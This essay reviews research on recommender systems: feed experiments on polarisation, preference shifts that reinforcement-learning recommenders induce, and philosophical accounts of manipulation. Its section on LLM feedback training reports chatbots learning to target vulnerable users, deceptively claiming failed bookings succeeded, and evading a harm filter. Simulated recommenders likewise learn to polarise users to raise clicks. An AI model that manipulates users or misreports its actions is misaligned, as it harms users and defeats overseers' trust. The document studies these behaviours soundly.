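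The choice of outcome seems to matter more. People can easily tell whether a tweet annoyed them, and participants in the Twitter audit were asked about each tweet straight away. Feelings about a political party build up over years, and a few weeks of different posts do little to change those feelings. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in people's opinions about current events but not in their affective polarisation.

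The effect on polarisation also depends on how the feed is changed. Neither Meta nor X users became detectably less polarised when they switched to a chronological feed, but polarisation fell when researchers moved hostile posts down. Switching to a chronological feed stops hostile posts from being ranked higher, but it also changes many other things that could offset this. Reducing posts from like-minded sources had no effect either, perhaps because it selected posts by who wrote them rather than by how hostile they were.

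Even so, the results on polarisation conflict less than they seem to. The pooled effect of the five new rankings was 0.027 standard deviations. Meta's experiments could rule out only effects larger than roughly 0.03, so they could easily have missed an effect of 0.027 on Facebook.

The length of the experiments explains little about why their results differ. The week-long experiment on X found a larger change in polarisation than the six-month one, while Meta's three-month experiment found none. Longer experiments give people time to adjust to a new feed, and Stray and colleagues think six months is enough to measure a lasting effect. But none of the experiments lasted long enough, or included enough people, for writers to start producing different posts.

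### Newest first as a stand-in for value

Researchers often use a chronological feed as the baseline because it is easy to define and users can see how it works. Users also chose the accounts in it. People's values have a correlation of 0.30 with the posts of accounts they follow, which suggests that those choices carry some information about what they care about.

People can follow an account without wanting to see everything it posts. Suppose someone follows a newspaper that posts 50 times a day and 49 friends who each post once a day. A chronological feed gives the newspaper just over half of the space, even if the person cares far more about the friends. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, posts from news organisations made up about 27% of chronological feeds and 11% of ranked ones. Some users may want the larger share of news, but its presence in a chronological feed isn't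 evidence that they do.

Time spent on a chronological feed is just as hard to interpret. People may close it early because they have caught up with their friends, or because they are tired of scrolling past a newspaper's posts. Meta's users left sooner when their feeds were chronological, but they also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so the shorter visits are poor evidence that they had been wasting time on the ranked feed. On Twitter, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the newest ones overall.

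A fairer baseline might give each followed account an equal chance to appear, or let people choose how often to see it. The experimenter could run this feed alongside the chronological and engagement-based ones and ask people about individual posts in all three. If people preferred the equal-chance feed to the chronological one, the volume of posts from busy accounts would be part of the problem with the chronological feed.

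However, the ranking can influence any baseline made of followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on X's ranked feed with those of people who had stayed on the chronological one. Posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in the first group's chronological feeds because the ranking had changed whom they followed.

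## Detecting changes in what users want

Researchers can count the accounts that a ranking has led people to follow. What a recommender shows its users may also change what they want. This change, called a preference shift, is much harder to observe. It can distort survey results as easily as click counts, because people whose tastes have moved towards what the recommender offers may honestly say they are glad to have seen it.

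### When a shift pays

Suppose a news app shows a reader one story per session. She clicks 30% of the stories in a varied selection but only 10% of football stories. After ten sessions of nothing but football she becomes a fan, and from then on she clicks 50% of them. Over $H$ sessions the varied selection gets $0.3H$ clicks, while football gets

$$10\times0.1+0.5\,(H-10)=0.5H-4$$

Football gets more clicks when $H$ is above 20. Over 30 sessions it gets 11 clicks and the varied selection gets 9, so a system that maximises clicks over 30 sessions would do best by turning her into a football fan. Developers usually train such a system with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions gives the highest total reward.

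*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for a user who has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return from the second to the first. If the second set allows a higher average reward per session than the first, shifting the user is the best strategy over a long enough period, because the gain keeps growing and eventually exceeds the fixed loss from the early sessions.

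Rewarding the system over a shorter period removes some of these incentives. A system rewarded over ten sessions gains nothing from making the reader a football fan if the benefit comes only after the tenth. But a short period also encourages clickbait, which gets a click now and makes the user trust the recommendations less later. A system rewarded only for the next click will choose it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer periods. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of period removes every incentive to influence users.

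A short-sighted system can also change what people want without benefiting from the change. If a reader clicks on politics stories 31% of the time and science stories 30%, the system will show her politics. If seeing politics makes her more interested in it, the gap will widen, and her tastes may become much narrower.

### Short-sighted learners under long-sighted selection

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, examined whether training a system on immediate results is enough to keep it short-sighted. They call an incentive hidden if the system learns to act as though the incentive weren't there, and they looked for changes to training that would reveal such incentives.

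One of their tests is a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A program that learns only from the current round should still defect, and in the basic version of the test it did.

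The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from the current round. But cooperative copies tended to have higher scores when the copies were compared, so cooperation spread, especially in large populations. This happened even when the comparison covered a single round, probably because a copy that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated in the previous round and to be benefiting from it.

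A company that compares versions of its ranking model by monthly use and keeps the winners is running an outer process of this kind, even if each version predicts only the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple simulation of news recommendation. It assumed that users became more interested in whatever topic the system put at the top, and that users who liked its choices visited more often. With the outer process, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience. Among equally accurate systems, those with the outer process shifted users more when accuracy was above about 60% and less when it was below that.

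As a remedy, the researchers moved the programs between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one program's cooperation went to the next program to arrive. This brought cooperation down to nearly its original level in most versions of the game, but it didn't work for the news recommender.

### Polarising first and pleasing later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define tampering by comparing two recommenders. One is trained normally, and the other is trained the same way in a world where recommendations have no effect on what users want. If the two would ever make different choices in the same situation, the first is exploiting its influence on users. The test doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions, but the second world can only be simulated.

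Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Each time left-wing users see a right-wing article, their chance of clicking left-wing articles goes up on average, to a maximum of 75%. Right-wing users likewise become more likely to click right-wing articles when they see left-wing ones. The researchers based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan.

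Tampering can increase a recommender's total clicks. Suppose each right-wing article multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking left-wing articles by 1.1 (an invented figure). Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks. Seven right-wing articles shown first would get only 0.7 clicks but raise the chance from 40% to the 75% limit. The remaining 23 left-wing articles would then get 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18.

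The recommender learned a strategy of this kind. In the first quarter of the session it mostly identified which side the user was on, in the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the other side, and in the second half it showed articles the user agreed with. It did the same with types of user that weren't in its training. With a centrist user, whom the rule didn't affect, it showed centrist articles.

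A much cruder recommender earned similar rewards by choosing at random for ten articles and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy when a less manipulative one was about as good. It also suggests that an operator could give up the strategy without losing much reward. The simulation shows that an ordinary learning method can find and exploit an influence on users if one exists, but it doesn't establish that real users respond to opposing articles as the simulated users do.

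### Predicting a shift before launch

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that before operators release a new ranking, they estimate how it would change users' preferences. The method has four steps.

The first is to learn how preferences move. The operator has records of the lists each user saw and the items they chose. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates their current preferences $u$. A fixed rule then turns those preferences into a prediction of what they will choose from the next list:

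$$P(\text{choose }x)=\frac{e^{\beta\,u\cdot x}}{\sum_{x'}e^{\beta\,u\cdot x'}}$$

Here $u\cdot x$ is how well item $x$ matches the preferences, the sum runs over the items on the list, and $\beta$ is how consistently the user picks the best match. With $\beta=1$ and two items that score 1 and 0, the user picks the better match 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices fit the real ones, without any data on what the preferences were.

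The second step is to simulate the new ranking. The software takes a user's real history, has the new ranking produce a list, draws a choice from the predicted probabilities, and adds the list and the choice to the history. It then estimates the preferences again and repeats the process. Many runs of this simulation give a forecast of how each user's preferences would change under the new ranking.

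In the third step, the operator chooses some shifts to treat as safe and measures how far the forecast departs from them. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. One is no change at all, and the other is how the user's preferences would have developed with random recommendations, which they call natural shifts. The distance from a baseline is

$$D=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[u_t\cdot x_t-u_t^{\text{safe}}\cdot x_t\right]$$

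The first term is how well the chosen items suit the user's preferences at that time, and the second is how well they would suit the user's preferences under the baseline. If ten chosen items each score 0.9 by the user's new preferences and 0.2 by their original ones, the distance is 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7.

Finally, the operator trains the ranking on engagement minus a penalty for each distance. If the penalty is a third of each, the terms rearrange into

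$$\tfrac13\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[u_t\cdot x_t+u_0\cdot x_t+u_t^{\text{random}}\cdot x_t\right]$$

so the ranking has to find items that would suit the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become with random recommendations. The researchers used these equal weights in their experiments.

### What the penalty did

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because researchers can know users' true preferences only in a simulation. Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees chose more consistently, which made them more profitable. The network was trained on 7,500 histories of ten choices each, and it estimated preferences nearly as well as a calculation that used the users'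 true rules.

The table shows the scores when training and evaluation both used the true rules. Each column applies a different set of preferences to the same choices:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
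| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement and drove most users into one small region of the circle. What they chose there had slightly negative value by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%, a loss that a company would notice. The penalised recommenders' higher totals are also weak evidence that users were better off, since those recommenders were trained to maximise that total.

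In practice an operator would have to train and evaluate the ranking with the learned network, which makes mistakes. When the researchers did this, the penalised long-term recommender had a true total of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The network estimated 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked the two correctly but scored the harmful, unpenalised recommender about twice as high as it should have.

### Giving no credit for the shift

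An operator could instead leave preferences free to change but stop rewarding the system for changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this by removing one path from the causal diagram, the one that runs from recommendations through preferences to reward. Let $R(a,W)$ be the reward for recommendations $a$ when users have preferences $W$. Ordinary training maximises $R(a,W_a)$, where $W_a$ is what users come to want after seeing $a$. The path-specific objective is

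$$R(a,W_{\bar a})$$

where $W_{\bar a}$ is what they would have wanted after some default recommendations $\bar a$.

For the reader who could become a football fan, the calculation would use her current tastes. Thirty football stories would get only 3 clicks and the varied selection would get 9, so the system would have no incentive to turn her into a fan. If she became a fan for another reason, such as a new friend, the system could learn this and recommend football.

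Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They set the default preferences in three ways, by simulating random recommendations, by assuming a simple rule for natural change, and by freezing preferences where they were. All three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. The simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see, so even completely random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender shows them the same topics repeatedly.

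The method is therefore safe only if a system with no incentive to change people does them no harm, and Farquhar and colleagues say this is hard to prove. They also allowed the system to build users' loyalty to the service. On a real platform, loyalty could include the kind of habit people in the addiction experiment paid to limit, and the method would not remove the incentive to build it.

Another problem is that no experiment can identify the path-specific effect beyond a single step without extra assumptions, because the reader would have to see thirty football stories while keeping the tastes of someone who hadn't seen them. Operators can calculate the effect in a simulator, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator.

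### Which preferences should count

Both methods require a choice between a person's earlier and later judgements when the two conflict. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and rates it −100. Once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further one +100. If the system uses Bob's rating at the time, showing him three is worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and it will convert him.

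The paper compares eight objectives and finds a weakness in each:

| What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction by the user's preferences at each moment | Rewards moving people to tastes that are easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction by their final preferences | Ignores any objection they had before they changed |
| Satisfaction by their initial preferences | Can lock in tastes they would have outgrown |
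| Satisfaction by the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them improve on those preferences |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Immediate satisfaction only | Still allows clickbait |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Benefits that every possible version of the user accepts | Often permits only doing nothing |

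Using people's initial preferences can cause the influence it is meant to prevent, even though it seems the most cautious of these options. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one, and living as a poet will make him hate it. The system will still keep him working as a poet, because that is what he initially wanted.

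The last objective in the table is the paper's own proposal. It allows a policy $\pi$ only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\text{no system})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

where each $\theta$ is a version of the user that the system could bring about, and $EU_\theta$ is how that version would rate the whole outcome. A language course might pass, if the person before and after it would both prefer having taken it. Showing Bob conspiracy theories fails, because his original self objects. But every possible self has a veto, including ones that only manipulation could produce, so the rule may block a change that nearly all of them would welcome.

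The numbers alone don't settle which of Bob's selves to trust. The same −100 and +100 could describe a listener who can't stand opera until she has heard a lot of it. Most people would call her change learning and Bob's manipulation, although a distance measure would give both the same score. Judging the difference requires information about how the change came about, such as whether the person heard good reasons or only heard the same thing many times. (Whether an influence respects a person's autonomy is partly an ethical question.)

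### No neutral feed

All these methods also need a baseline for what would have happened without the recommender. On a platform where 80% of the videos are about games, random recommendations would mostly show people games, and might turn many of them into gamers. Carroll and colleagues call the effects of random recommendations "natural", but in their simulation the random feed also moved users, towards the side of the circle opposite the one the engagement-based rankings favoured.

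Freezing people's preferences isn't neutral either. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the platform. A system that relies on an old model of the user's tastes would keep showing them little politics, which would serve them poorly. An operator could measure the shift in preferences against several baselines and take it more seriously if it appears against all of them, but this wouldn't help if every baseline drew on the same lopsided supply of videos.

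### Inferring preferences from clicks

The network in the 2022 method learns about preferences only from choices, so its estimates of preferences can include the effects of other causes. Suppose a user's click rate on angry posts rises from 20% to 40%, partly because the posts have better headlines or higher positions. If the choice rule leaves out those factors, the method will count the whole rise as a preference shift.

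The formula for choices contains preferences only as the product $\beta u$, so it predicts the same choices whether someone's preferences are twice as strong or they act on them twice as consistently. Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem in their simulation by assuming that the operator knows the choice rule. They found that using a somewhat wrong rule did little damage, and that wrong rules predicted choices less well, which could help an operator find a better one. However, a rule that predicts clicks very well can still be wrong about why people click.

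An experiment could reduce the ambiguity by separating the period of influence from the period of measurement. The operator would give two randomly assigned groups different rankings for several months, then show both groups the same items with the same headlines in a random order. Position, framing and supply would be equal in this test, so a difference in clicks would show that the earlier rankings had changed the users. Asking users whether they welcomed each item would help separate a new taste from a new habit, and repeating the test months later would show whether the change lasted.

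How long a shift lasts matters. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) simulates users whose opinions move towards the content they click on but are also pulled back towards their original opinions. For example, take a user who starts at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1 and sees only content at 1, with weights of 0.4 on the original opinion, 0.2 on the current one and 0.4 on the content. If the user always clicks, their opinion settles at 0.5. If they then stop clicking, it falls to 0.17 after one step and 0.06 after two. Users in this model can protect themselves by clicking less when their opinion has drifted too far. This assumes that they notice the drift and that nothing else, such as the accounts they follow, has changed in the meantime.

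### Evidence from people

The simulations predict shifts that build up over many sessions, but most experiments on people are short. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, report naturalistic experiments on YouTube in which brief exposure to a filter bubble, a feed that mostly shows people views they already hold, did little to polarise them. We can infer less from this about the effects of years of use, or about tastes outside politics, where people may start with weaker commitments.

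Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, studied a much longer period, using Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. He tested the theory that companies make it harder for users to change their preferences because they profit from making users predictable. His measure, Barrier-to-Exit, is meant to capture how hard it is for a user to move away from a category of books. He modelled its trend over time, allowing for differences between users and between categories.

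A rising barrier would fit the theory, but it wouldn't show that Amazon's recommender was responsible. The range of books, the customers and the habit of rating things online also changed over those twenty years, and there was no randomised comparison group. The study concentrated on users who had changed their preferences, so it left out anyone whose preferences the recommendations had kept from changing, and those are the people the theory is most concerned with. Rystrøm warns about bias in the sample and doubts whether the measure captures difficulty in changing preferences. He calls for measures that would allow comparisons between commercial and non-commercial systems.

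### Finding the susceptible few

A system may learn to influence only a small group of its users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) demonstrated this with chatbots trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their incentive is similar to a recommender's, since both are rewarded for how users react. The users in the experiment were simulated by language models, so the results show that training can produce this behavior but don't measure how often it would affect real people.

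In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about urges such as taking drugs or stealing. Some users gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged these urges, while the others preferred sound advice. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background information and encouraged them, while still giving the other 98% suitable advice. It could identify them even when the information didn't describe them as gullible.

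These conversations lasted a single turn, so the chatbot exploited weaknesses the users already had rather than creating new preferences. Another set of conversations came closer to changing what users wanted. Users who weren't sure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking for the first time, asked for advice and rated the chatbot after acting on it. The researchers had arranged for those who went ahead to enjoy it and give higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Training on conversations of up to ten turns didn't make the harm noticeably worse, but the researchers think this was because the training became unstable.

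Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but not always. In conversations about booking travel, the chatbot had learned to hide errors by saying that a booking had gone through. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

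Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the original chatbot and the one that targeted 2% of users. Harm to so few users would also be hard to detect in a randomised trial. If a system harms 2% of its users by one standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest, the average harm is 0.02 standard deviations. By the usual standards, an experimenter would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect it. If the experimenter knew who the 2% were, 16 of them in each group would be enough.

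An operator can look for them in its own data by checking which kinds of user reward responses that an outside judge considers harmful. Williams and colleagues found that a language model judged fairly well when the harm was obvious, as in the therapy conversations, but often missed the subtler manipulation in the advice and booking conversations. The search also has to cover the kinds of conversation the system trained on, which outsiders can rarely access.

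## The ethics of optimising for engagement without users' knowledge

Suppose a language model writes two headlines for article B, and the news app's software tests them without any employee reading either. The software keeps the vivid one because 12% of viewers click it, compared with 7% for the plain one. The vivid headline leaves out a fact that would have let most readers know they could skip the story, and 70% of the clicks on it are unwelcome. Whether the app has manipulated its readers depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers dispute, especially for cases like this one, where no person intended the effect.

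### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgement and coercion removes the acceptable alternatives, but manipulation interferes with how someone decides without their noticing. For example, if a man loves martinis but shouldn't drink, friends who parade martinis in front of him are tempting him, but he can see what they are doing and take it into account. Friends who secretly agree to put him off drinking by posting articles about the calories in alcohol are manipulating him, even though he would agree that he ought to drink less.

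Susser and colleagues consider an influence open if people's ordinary assumptions about who is behind it, and why, are roughly right, even if they don't understand its psychology. Frightening pictures on cigarette packets pass this test, because people can guess that health officials want them to stop smoking. The pictures would be manipulative if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for them to move people from smoking to drinking. B's vivid headline is in plain view, but most readers assume that a news headline gives them the main point of the story, and this one doesn't.

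However, Susser and colleagues also require that somebody intend the influence to be hidden, and here nobody did. Their broader category, "manipulative practices", covers strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. It is unclear whether this includes a company that keeps whatever raises clicks, knowing how often clickbait does so. The company could expect clickbait, but manipulation in their sense still requires an intention, and a fully automated test has none. The category better fits a company that knows what its software tends to find and avoids checking the results.

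On this account, pressure is also less likely to count as manipulation if people can see it. Uber's app offers drivers the next ride before they have finished the current one, much as Netflix queues the next episode. Susser and colleagues say this isn't obviously manipulative, because drivers probably understand what is happening. By the same reasoning, autoplay wouldn't be manipulative, even though it made sittings longer in the Netflix trial. They are more critical of Uber's maps of busy areas, which mixed current demand with predictions and so misled drivers about where they could earn more.

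### Too little reflection, or a mistake

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) defines an effort to influence people's choices as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation, whether or not the influence is hidden. The app's test is certainly an effort to influence choices, but it is less clear how much reflection a headline should encourage before someone spends two minutes on an article. Sunstein treats the redesign of a website to draw customers to the most expensive products as a borderline case. A click is a smaller commitment than a purchase, though a feed prompts a great many clicks. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he gives social media as an example, saying that people can be manipulated into using it for hours.

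Susser and colleagues object that the word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition of manipulation brings in a moral judgement. If police are right to trick a kidnapper, one could say that they engaged his reflection as much as he deserved and therefore didn't manipulate him. Sunstein replies that the word refers to the amount of reflection, not to whether the influence is justified.

He also suggests that people who have been manipulated often feel justifiably betrayed afterwards. The app comes close to measuring this when it asks readers whether an article was worth their time, but they may also say no when an honest headline leads to a disappointing article. It would be better to tell readers the missing fact and ask whether they would still have clicked.

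The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the mistakes it causes. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), describes two kinds of mistake. The first is a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or too much attention to something unimportant. The second is a choice that goes against the person's own better judgement. B's vivid headline causes the first kind by making readers expect a different article. Autoplay could cause the second, so on Noggle's account it can be manipulative even when viewers know exactly how it works, if they watch longer than they think they should.

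Whether the app manipulates readers depends on whose standard decides what is a mistake. In Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator tries to make someone fall short of what the manipulator regards as the ideal. The app's software has no view about what readers ought to believe, so by this standard it can't manipulate them. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, ask whether the belief or reason is in fact faulty. The one the headline gives readers is faulty, whatever anyone at the company thought.

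### Indifference to reasons

In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that someone acts manipulatively if they want a person to do something and choose a means without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person has to do it. On this account, a meditation app's reminders are manipulative if the designers chose them because they raise use, regardless of their other effects, but not if the designers chose them to show users that they had a reason to meditate.

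This makes the headline an easy case, because a rule that keeps whichever version gets more clicks takes no account of readers' reasons. Klenk's verdict would be the same for article A's vivid headline, which brought in 3 more welcome clicks per 100 views and no more unwelcome ones. It may seem odd to call that manipulation. Klenk accepts that his definition is broad and covers a lot of ordinary selling, but he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. (He later replaced the word "careless" with "indifferent", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "careless" suggested lazy people when many manipulators are clever planners.)

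His account also changes what evidence an investigator needs. They would have to know the company's rules for launching a headline, but wouldn't need any data on readers. An app that kept the headline with the most clicks that readers said they welcomed would come much closer to passing his test, since readers' answers partly reflect whether the headline gave them a good reason to click.

### When nobody intended the effect

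The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses nearly the same case, an algorithm that tries out content, interfaces and notifications and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. The table applies the four accounts to the headline and to autoplay:

| Account | An editor knew the headline misled | No person noticed | Autoplay that viewers understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Manipulation | Not strictly, but possibly a manipulative practice | Probably not |
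| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Manipulation, if readers had too little chance to reflect | The same | Borderline |
| Induced mistake (Noggle) | Manipulation | Only by an objective standard | Manipulation, if viewers act against their better judgement |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Manipulation, if the editor chose it only for clicks | The same, by the company | Manipulation, if the company chose it only for viewing time |

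If manipulation requires intent, a company could escape the charge by letting software choose a headline that an editor would deserve blame for choosing. Philosophers had begun to loosen the requirement for other reasons. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate by aiming to get their way and being reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her, apparently to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend that.

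Those examples involve people, who have motives even when they don't recognise them. Some philosophers therefore say that software manipulates only in a looser sense. Klenk's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses on influence that is "non-accidental", with recommender systems among the examples. The headline fits this description because, although nobody wanted to mislead readers, the software kept it for the clicks it got by misleading them.

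Another option is to hold the designers responsible if they didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation. This seems the most useful answer in practice, because the designers intended to raise clicks, chose the rule, and could have checked what kinds of headline it favoured.

### The case for optimising engagement

A defender of engagement-based ranking could accept all this and still think the practice justified. Philosophers commonly hold that manipulation is usually wrong to some extent, but that good enough reasons can outweigh this. Few hold that it is always wrong all things considered.

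Defenders of optimising for engagement give several reasons for it. People open the app every day, have a fair idea of what they will find there, and could delete it in seconds. Some item has to appear first, and ranking by clicks at least relies on readers' choices rather than an editor's view of what they should read. Advertising pays for the service, so people who couldn't afford a subscription get the same news as everyone else. And critics who want to rank by something other than what people choose would be overruling users for their own good.

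As with moreish content, people's repeat visits show only that visiting seems better to them than the alternative. Readers could return every day even if misleading headlines had halved the benefit they got from each visit.

Being free to leave doesn't rule out manipulation either. The philosopher Sarah Buss points out that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make their own choices. She concludes that manipulation damages autonomy less than people think, which would help someone defending optimisation for engagement. But a reader with false beliefs about an article is less able to get what she wants, even if the choice to click is hers. Lazar and colleagues take the moderate position that users can switch platforms or find things in other ways, but do so less often because relying on an opaque system that is hard to steer makes this more difficult.

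Adding controls to an app doesn't necessarily make users freer. Stray and colleagues cite research showing that controls with no effect can still make users more satisfied, while users may not notice even large effects of controls that work. Users' feeling of control is therefore not enough to show that they control their feeds.

The defender is right that every list needs an order and that no order is neutral. Lazar and colleagues add that a purely chronological feed leaves each person to find what matters among everything their contacts post. But having to choose an order doesn't make every reason for choosing one acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man in a crowded subway car on his way to a job interview. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, the app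 must give article B some headline, but choosing one because it misleads can still be wrong.

The argument from funding is stronger. In the earlier factorial test, vivid headlines on both articles brought 30 clicks for every 100 views of each. Switching only B to its plain headline would reduce that to 25. If advertisers paid by the click, the app would lose a sixth of its income from these articles, while welcome clicks would rise only from 17.1 to 17.7. A small publisher might not survive such a loss, and its readers would then lose the good articles too.

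It is less clear how often companies face this choice. Stray and colleagues note that in many settings, optimising content doesn't directly increase revenue. A subscription service needs people to stay for months, and even services funded by advertising often use a separate system to select the ads. Where the trade-off is real, the need for funding may justify some manipulation, but a company that could earn the money without manipulating users ought to do so. If a company thinks providing free news justifies misleading headlines, it could also tell readers about this trade-off and offer a version without such headlines.

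### Whose judgement is paternalistic?

Sunstein traces the objection to paternalism back to John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who thought that people usually know their own interests better than outsiders do. The objection also has a class element. In a comment on a book about manipulative marketing, Sarah Skwire suggested that critics may call a practice manipulative because people made choices the critics consider irrational. Someone who enjoys celebrity gossip might reasonably suspect the same motive behind a proposal to rank gossip lower.

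But Sunstein uses Mill's premise, that people are the best judges of their own interests, against manipulation. If the premise is right, people should have a chance to judge without interference, and a headline that hides the key fact makes that harder. Correcting the headline doesn't overrule readers, because they can still open the article. Removing the article because it isn't good for them would be paternalistic.

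Ranking often falls between these two. Stray and colleagues ask what a platform should do if it can infer that a user has an eating disorder, the user asks for dieting videos, and research suggests that such videos do harm. Withholding the videos might protect the user but would go against what they clearly asked for. The case for stepping in is strongest when the likely harm is serious and an illness affects the choice, neither of which is true of most clicks on gossip.

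By Klenk's definition, even a well-meaning designer who steers people towards healthier choices manipulates them if he picks whatever method works and doesn't care whether it shows them why those choices are better. A feed tuned by software to raise well-being scores could be as manipulative as one tuned for clicks, though it would probably do less harm.

### Does telling people cure it?

Susser and colleagues think the problem is largely solved once people know that someone is trying to influence them, because they can then weigh that fact like any other and regain control of the decision. So the app might put a note under B's headline saying, "We chose this headline because it got the most clicks."

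Klenk replies that some influences work on people who know all about them. In one of his examples, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. In another, Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter favours posts that stir up hostility. She knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her, but still feels more resentful after reading their posts. Klenk thinks both women are being manipulated.

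Susser and colleagues argue that in cases like this, if a person knows about an influence and can't resist it, it has coerced her. If she can resist and doesn't, they say she has acted for her own reasons, though bad ones. Coercion seems the wrong word for what happened to Marianne, since nobody has threatened her or taken away her options. Even if we agreed not to call the influence manipulation, she would still be more resentful than she wants to be.

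Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. The same headline would manipulate a reader who missed the note but not one who read it. He worries that this puts the burden of detecting manipulation on its victims, and that governments will prefer educating the public to restraining companies.

The app could measure the note's effect by showing it to a random half of readers. Suppose the vivid headline's advantage is 4 clicks per 100 views among those readers and 5 among the rest. Those 4 extra clicks could come from people who didn't read the note, people who read it and clicked anyway because they like such headlines, or people who couldn't resist. The app could separate these groups fairly well by asking readers what the note said and whether they were glad they had clicked. There would be little left to object to if most of those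 who understood the note were glad, but if most were sorry, the note would not have protected them from the influence it warned them about.

A notice can itself be manipulative, as Klenk (2023) argues of attempts at transparency in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*. For example, the app could test twenty versions of its notice and keep the one that leads the fewest people to change their settings. Every word might be true, but the company would have chosen the notice without caring whether it helped readers decide. A simpler remedy for B's headline is to put the missing fact back in, because readers need to know what the article is about more than how the software picked the headline.

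### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Companies routinely test changes on users. The best-known dispute about such tests began with a 2014 scientific paper, *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*, by Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. For one week in January 2012, they had changed the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether emotions spread through the network.

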